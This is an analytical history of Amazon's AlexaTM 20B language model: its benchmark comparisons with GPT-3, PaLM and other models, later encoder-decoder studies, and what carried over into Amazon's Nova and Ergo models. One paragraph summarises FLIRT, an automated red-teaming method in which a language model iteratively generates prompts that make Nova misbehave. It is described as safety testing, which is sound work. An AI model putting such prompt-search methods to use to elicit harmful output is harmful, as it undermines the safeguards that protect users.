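GPT-3 outperformed AlexaTM 20B on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, but only when the prompt included a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Without the phrase, AlexaTM 20B solved 4.7% of the problems and GPT-3 solved 3.3%. Adding it raised GPT-3 to 19.0% but AlexaTM 20B to only 6.0%. Other models of up to 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the phrase, and Soltan and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning depends on model size.

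### How much the encoder explains

Soltan and colleagues tested their explanation mainly by comparing AlexaTM 20B with PaLM, which has 27 times as many parameters. If reading in both directions matters most for long inputs, AlexaTM 20B should do best at summarising articles and have a smaller advantage when turning a few facts into a sentence. The scores below are ROUGE-2.

| Task | AlexaTM 20B, one-shot | PaLM 540B, one-shot | AlexaTM 20B, fine-tuned | PaLM 540B, fine-tuned |
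|---|---|---|---|---|
| German summaries | 28.5 | 12.8 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| Spanish summaries | 5.2 | 3.6 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| English summaries | 11.7 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 21.3 | 35.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Sentences from a knowledge base | 20.0 | 44.4 | 49.0 | 49.3 |

The one-shot results broadly match the prediction. AlexaTM 20B did far better than PaLM on German summaries but far worse on both short-input tasks. The two models were close on English summaries, with PaLM slightly ahead on ROUGE-2 and AlexaTM 20B on a related measure, ROUGE-L (25.7 against 24.4).

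Soltan and colleagues took the summarisation results as evidence of an inherent weakness in decoder-only models. The fine-tuned scores make this doubtful for German, where the gap between AlexaTM 20B and PaLM shrinks from 15.7 points to 0.6. Fine-tuning does not enable PaLM to process text in both directions, so its low one-shot score must have had some other cause, such as a failure to follow the prompt. The gaps on short inputs also almost disappear. In English, however, AlexaTM 20B goes from slightly behind PaLM to three points ahead after fine-tuning, which is better evidence that an encoder helps.

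PaLM's French-to-German scores show how much a prompt can distort a comparison. With one example in the prompt, AlexaTM 20B scored 24.2 and PaLM scored 9.5. But PaLM had scored 25.2 with no examples, so the 9.5 is a poor measure of how well it could translate.

T5 XXL, a sequence-to-sequence model with 11 billion parameters, also scored higher than PaLM on German summarization. Amazon tested a version that Google had trained further to continue text, and it scored 18.8 with one example, compared with PaLM's 12.8. The encoder could explain the difference, but so could the prompts, because Amazon ran AlexaTM 20B and T5 XXL itself and took PaLM's scores from Google.

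UL2 20B is a closer match for AlexaTM 20B. It is a sequence-to-sequence model of the same size, and Google trained it on a similar mix of tasks and the same number of tokens, but only in English. On English summaries it scored 8.6, below both AlexaTM 20B and PaLM. Its zero-shot SuperGLUE average without WiC is 64.9, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3 and 65.3 for a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. An encoder and a mixed training task were therefore not enough to match GPT-3.

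AlexaTM 20B differed from GPT-3 in its languages, prompts and length of training as well as its architecture. The longer training alone might have let a smaller model match GPT-3. To isolate the encoder's effect, Amazon would have had to train a decoder-only model on the same text with the same amount of computation, and Soltan and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Controlled comparisons

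In 2022 Wang and colleagues compared architectures and training tasks in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They matched an encoder-decoder of 11 billion parameters with a decoder-only model of 4.8 billion, since the two need similar amounts of computation. The decoder-only model did better straight after pretraining, but the encoder-decoder did better after instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Soltan and colleagues argued that this extra step was unnecessary and that the key was mixing denoising with CLM.

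Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the comparison in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, training both architectures on the same 1.6 trillion tokens at five sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoder, RedLLM, read the first half of each text and learned to predict the second half, while the decoder-only model learned to predict every token. After pretraining, RedLLM was poor at zero-shot tasks and far behind the decoder-only model at few-shot ones, even when the two predicted text about equally well. After instruction tuning, RedLLM caught up with the decoder-only model of the same size and needed less computation to run.

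Zhang and colleagues also tested Amazon's proposed mechanism by letting the decoder-only model read its input in both directions during instruction tuning. Its scores rose substantially, and it overtook RedLLM on zero-shot tasks. This supports Amazon's view that reading in both directions is useful, but it also means a model can get much of the benefit without a separate encoder. RedLLM still offered the better balance of quality and efficiency.

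Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, the work behind Google's T5Gemma models. They copied the weights of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, into both an encoder and a decoder, then trained the combined model on up to 2 trillion more tokens. With 2 billion parameters in each half, the combined model averaged 49.7 on a set of benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 47.9 for the original model. After instruction tuning and training on human feedback, the scores on a different set were 46.1 and 39.0. The combined model has twice as many parameters but takes about as much compute to run, because each token passes through only one half. The extra training may account for some of the gain.

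In both studies, the encoder-decoder did best relative to the alternative after instruction tuning, which AlexaTM 20B did not have. Neither study reproduced Amazon's mixture of denoising and CLM, and RedLLM stopped at 8 billion parameters, so Amazon's method could still have worked better at 20 billion. But the results make it less likely that the encoder explains AlexaTM 20B's lead over GPT-3 on tests that relied on prompts alone.

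### GPT-3 as the comparator

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, more than two years before Amazon presented AlexaTM 20B. By August 2022, OpenAI had also trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Soltan and colleagues cite that work but did not compare their model with these versions on SuperGLUE, SQuADv2 or translation. Instruction tuning teaches a model to give the kind of answer requested in the prompt, so an instruction-tuned GPT-3 would probably have avoided the zero on WiC.

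The only instruction-tuned model in Soltan and colleagues' results is T0, a descendant of T5 that appears just in the arithmetic test. They also included PaLM, which Google had published earlier in 2022. PaLM scored well above AlexaTM 20B on SuperGLUE (78.8 against 69.2) and SQuADv2 (80.8 against 74.3), and they acknowledged that a sequence-to-sequence model would have to be larger to match it.

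## From Alexa AI to Amazon AGI: what carried over

Amazon released AlexaTM 20B to researchers but never announced any use of it in Alexa. It opened a public code repository for the model in August 2022 and later offered the model through SageMaker JumpStart, its cloud service for running ready-made models. The repository's guide, *Alexa Teacher Models* (2022), lists an open-source licence for the code and a separate licence for the weights. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, describes the weights' licence as limited and non-commercial, so companies couldn't build products on the model.

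The model also needed a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 40 gigabytes, and Amazon's sample code splits them across four GPUs. To fine-tune it on a single eight-GPU machine, developers had to move part of the work into the machine's ordinary memory, and Amazon strongly recommended using several machines instead.

Amazon told ZDNet in August 2022 that AlexaTM 20B "is primarily a research project at this stage" (*Amazon's Alexa scientists demonstrate bigger AI isn't always better*). The company said the model might later enter production, but that it would use only a modified version with guardrails to develop Alexa features. That condition was reasonable, given the stereotypes and toxic text the team had found in its own tests.

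Researchers also worked with smaller models from the same family. Rosenbaum and colleagues explain that the 5-billion-parameter model behind LINGUIST was trained on 900 billion tokens, but only on denoising. *A Multi-Encoder Frozen-Decoder Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) used versions with 511 million and 2 billion parameters for tasks including summarisation, question answering and turning requests into structured commands. It kept the decoder fixed during fine-tuning, whereas Amazon had frozen the encoder early in AlexaTM 20B's training. Researchers were therefore still using the family more than two years after the 20B model appeared, though at a tenth of its size or less.

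### Prasad's role

Rohit Prasad joined Amazon in 2013, early in Alexa's development, and was its head scientist when the two AlexaTM papers appeared. He is not an author of either. Prem Natarajan is the last author of both, and in machine-learning papers the last author is often the senior researcher or head of the group. The papers came from an organisation whose science Prasad led, but they don't show what he contributed to the work.

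Prasad's public statements that year do show that the research matched his aims. At Amazon's re:MARS conference in June 2022, he spoke of "generalizable intelligence", meaning a system that could handle many tasks, adapt to changing surroundings, and learn new concepts with little human input. He meant something more modest than a machine that can do everything. Amazon Science used the same term when it introduced AlexaTM 20B two months later. In-context learning fits the requirement to learn new concepts with little human input well.

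Prasad took charge of all of Alexa in November 2022. In April 2023 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company was building a much larger and more general language model for the assistant. That August Jassy moved Prasad to a new position reporting directly to him. Voicebot's *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) quotes Jassy's internal email, which described "a central team building our most expansive Large Language Models". This team became the core of Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation. GeekWire notes that, despite its name, the group always focused more on advanced commercial models than on machines that match human intelligence.

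Jassy's email also indicates that the new team could draw on language model work from outside Alexa. He wrote that Amazon had already built several language models across the company, had others under way, and would now pool some of those resources. The cloud division, for example, had its own Titan models. Prasad brought experience from Alexa to the new team and kept some involvement there, while Daniel Rausch took over Alexa's product and business teams.

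Amazon demonstrated a new Alexa powered by a large language model in September 2023. In December 2024 the AGI organisation introduced Nova, a family of models for Amazon's cloud customers. Nova is the best source of evidence on what carried over from the Alexa research to Prasad's new organisation, because Amazon published a technical report and a list of the people who worked on it.

### What reached Nova

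The strongest evidence of continuity is the overlap in contributors. Ten of the 16 names on the AlexaTM 20B paper also appear in the contributor list of *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2024), Amazon AGI's technical report: Soltan, Ananthakrishnan, FitzGerald, Gupta, Hamza, Peris, Rosenbaum, Rumshisky, Satya Prakash and Triefenbach. The other six, Khan, Rawls, Sridhar, Verma, Tur and Natarajan, are not listed. Prasad is also on the Nova list.

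To be listed, contributors had to work in the Nova programme for at least a fifth of its duration and have a measurable effect on one of its models or services. Most of the AlexaTM 20B team, including its first three authors, therefore worked on Nova in some substantial way. But the list has several hundred names in alphabetical order and doesn't give their jobs, so it is unclear whether the ten designed the models, prepared data, ran safety tests or did something else. Matching by name also carries a small chance of confusing two people, especially with a common name such as Rahul Gupta.

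The methods have much less in common, as far as Amazon has described them.

| | AlexaTM 20B | Nova Pro, Lite and Micro |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Encoder-decoder transformer | Transformer, with no further detail |
| Parameters | 19.75 billion | Undisclosed |
| Input | Text | Text; also images, documents and video for Pro and Lite |
| Languages in training | 12 | More than 200, with emphasis on 15 |
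| Length of text | About 1,024 tokens in training | Up to 128,000 tokens for Micro and 300,000 for the others |
| Training after pretraining | None for the prompted model | Instruction tuning and training on human preferences |

Both families are transformers, but so were nearly all large language models of the period, so the shared architecture is little evidence that one descends from the other. Amazon doesn't specify whether Nova has a separate encoder for its text. The report mentions a text encoder in Canvas and Reel, Nova's image and video generators, where it converts a prompt into a form that guides the output, but Amazon doesn't say where that encoder came from.

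The final row of the table shows a clearer break. Soltan and colleagues had argued that the right mixture of pretraining tasks made additional training on many tasks unnecessary. The Nova team instead used what was by then the industry's usual method. It fine-tuned its models on example instructions and responses, trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and then used those preferences to train Nova further.

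Nova also departed from AlexaTM 20B's approach to languages. The 15 languages that Nova's developers emphasised include nine of the earlier model's 12, but not Marathi, Tamil or Telugu. AlexaTM 20B had made some of its largest gains in translating into and out of these three languages. Soltan and colleagues had also hoped their results would encourage direct translation between languages other than English, but the Nova report gives scores only for translation into and out of English.

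Distillation looks like a stronger link because it was the purpose of the original Alexa Teacher Model, and Amazon now offers it to Nova customers as a cloud service. But researchers had been distilling neural networks for years before Amazon built its pipeline, and many developers offer the technique. Amazon doesn't say whether the Nova service uses any of the Alexa team's code, or whether the small Nova models were distilled from the large one.

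Nova's training infrastructure is a similar clue. The Nova team divided the weights and the optimiser's extra numbers among many processors, as the AlexaTM 20B team had done with ZeRO. It used some Nvidia chips of the same type, along with newer Nvidia chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips. Justin Chiu, who co-wrote the 2022 account of how Amazon made ZeRO run faster on its cloud, also contributed to Nova. Some practical knowledge very probably carried over. But dividing a model this way is standard in large-scale training, and a team without any Alexa staff would have needed to do it too.

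The best documented methods that carried over to Nova are in safety testing. The Nova team measured bias with BOLD, a set of prompts that Dhamala, Gupta and other researchers, several of them at Alexa AI, had published in 2021. The team also adapted FLIRT, a method Gupta and other Amazon researchers had developed to search automatically for prompts that make a model misbehave. The search begins with a few harmful prompts written by people. A language model reads them and writes similar ones, which the team tests on Nova. The prompts that make Nova misbehave become examples for the next round. Neither BOLD nor FLIRT came from the AlexaTM 20B project.

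Amazon has documented no reuse of AlexaTM weights, code or training data in Nova, and the Nova report cites neither of the 2022 papers. Soltan and colleagues, however, stated that their encoder began with the weights of an earlier Alexa model. This difference suggests that Nova did not reuse AlexaTM, but companies disclosed much less by 2024. Amazon describes Nova's training data only in broad categories, including "proprietary data", which could cover almost anything the company owns. On the public record, AlexaTM contributed to Nova through its people and probably their experience, but there is no public evidence that Nova was built from the model itself.

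### Why early research did not lead to a leading product

Although Amazon had a capable language-model team and a widely used assistant before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its first Nova models did not lead the field. In Amazon's own comparison, Nova Pro scored 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 89.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nova Pro scored 46.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.0% and GPT-4o 48.4%. Nova Pro had the highest score on a test of following precise instructions, and it generated text faster than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amazon marketed the Nova models largely on speed and price.

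Mihail Eric, a former Alexa AI scientist, blamed the organisation in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System on the Planet* (2024). He recalled that researchers waited weeks for access to internal data, found much of it badly labelled, and had too little computing power for their experiments. Small teams in different places sometimes worked on the same problem and competed to avoid being absorbed by one another. Managers also expected research to serve a product soon, so his team had to keep justifying longer-term work.

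Fortune published a broader investigation in June 2024, based on interviews with more than a dozen former employees. They said the assistant shown in September 2023 was far from ready and its language model lagged behind competitors' models. Some said the researchers lacked data and specialised chips, and that Amazon had repeatedly prioritised generative AI for its cloud business over the new Alexa. Amazon replied that the information was out of date and did not reflect the current model. It said it had access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips, and denied that Alexa had lost priority.

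The two sides were partly talking about different things. Amazon's total stock of chips in 2024 doesn't show how many Alexa's researchers could use, then or earlier. Eric left before AlexaTM 20B appeared, so his experience may not describe that project. Its training run used 128 modern GPUs for four months, so at least one Alexa team could get that much hardware. Those were far better conditions than he remembered, but Google had trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own chips. The 2022 record therefore supports a milder version of the complaint, that Alexa's researchers had substantial resources but far fewer than the developers they compared themselves with.

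The papers also give some support to Eric's point about short-term products. The pipeline that produced 17-million-parameter students clearly fit into the existing assistant, and the team could measure its effect on users. A 20-billion-parameter model that wrote free text would have required a different assistant, along with safeguards and much more computing power for every request. This doesn't prove that managers held the larger model back. The team's technical choices mattered too, since AlexaTM 20B had no instruction tuning and performed poorly on multi-step reasoning.

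Former employees are also an imperfect source on why a project struggled, because they may have had worse experiences than those who stayed. But an Amazon executive later supported the basic judgement that the company had fallen behind. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* reports that in 2026 Peter DeSantis, by then the head of Amazon's model development, told CNBC that the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work. He did not endorse any particular explanation.

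### The end of Prasad's organisation

In December 2025 Jassy announced that Prasad would leave Amazon at the end of the year. His message to staff, which Amazon published, credited Prasad with leading the creation of Nova and the AGI organisation over the previous two years. Jassy said this work had produced 12 foundation models and attracted tens of thousands of companies as users.

Jassy placed the AGI team in a larger organisation under DeSantis, along with Amazon's chip design and quantum computing groups. DeSantis had spent much of his 27 years at the company building its cloud infrastructure, and Jassy wanted him to develop models, chips and cloud software together. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics and reinforcement-learning researcher, took over the team that builds the base models. He had joined Amazon in 2024 from Covariant, a robotics company he co-founded. Neither man came from Alexa,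 so leadership of Amazon's main language models moved outside the group that had produced AlexaTM.

In 2026 Amazon cut jobs in the AGI organisation and closed its San Francisco site, home of the AGI Lab. The lab was only one part of the organisation Prasad had led. According to GeekWire, Amazon founded it in December 2024 around several dozen people from Adept, a start-up that built software agents. It reportedly grew to about 80 people. David Luan, its head and Adept's co-founder, had already left in February. Because the lab began mainly with people from outside Amazon, its closure is weak evidence of what happened to the former Alexa researchers.

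The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described the closure of the barely 18-month-old lab as a retreat from the race to build the most capable models. Amazon told GeekWire that Abbeel's research would continue, and later events support that claim.

Citing people familiar with the matter, Business Insider reported in late July 2026 that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova family (relayed in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, 2026). The affected models included Premier and Omni, two of the most advanced, and the image and video generators Canvas and Reel. Amazon would keep supporting existing customers but would no longer prioritize the models. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Amazon was moving resources to Abbeel's group, now called Frontier Model Research, for one new flagship model.

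That model, Ergo, appeared on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference. Amazon designed it for programming and for long tasks that it carries out on its own. According to Jin Lei of the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through a small selection of the model's sub-networks. The 55 billion parameters used for each token are nearly three times AlexaTM 20B's total.

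Amazon (2026) published results that put Ergo near the top of models with public weights. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2%, behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9%) but ahead of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). Both closed models beat Ergo on programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company had kept out of training and considers a more objective test. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.8%, compared with 65.4% for Ergo and 58.6% for Kimi. Ergo was also faster than Kimi on those tasks and cost about 10% less.

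These results fit the assessment of Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who said Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*).

Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) calls Ergo the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself. Researchers could already obtain the weights of AlexaTM 20B in 2022, so this description is accurate only if an open-weight model must also allow commercial use. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, explicitly invited developers to build Ergo into their commercial products.
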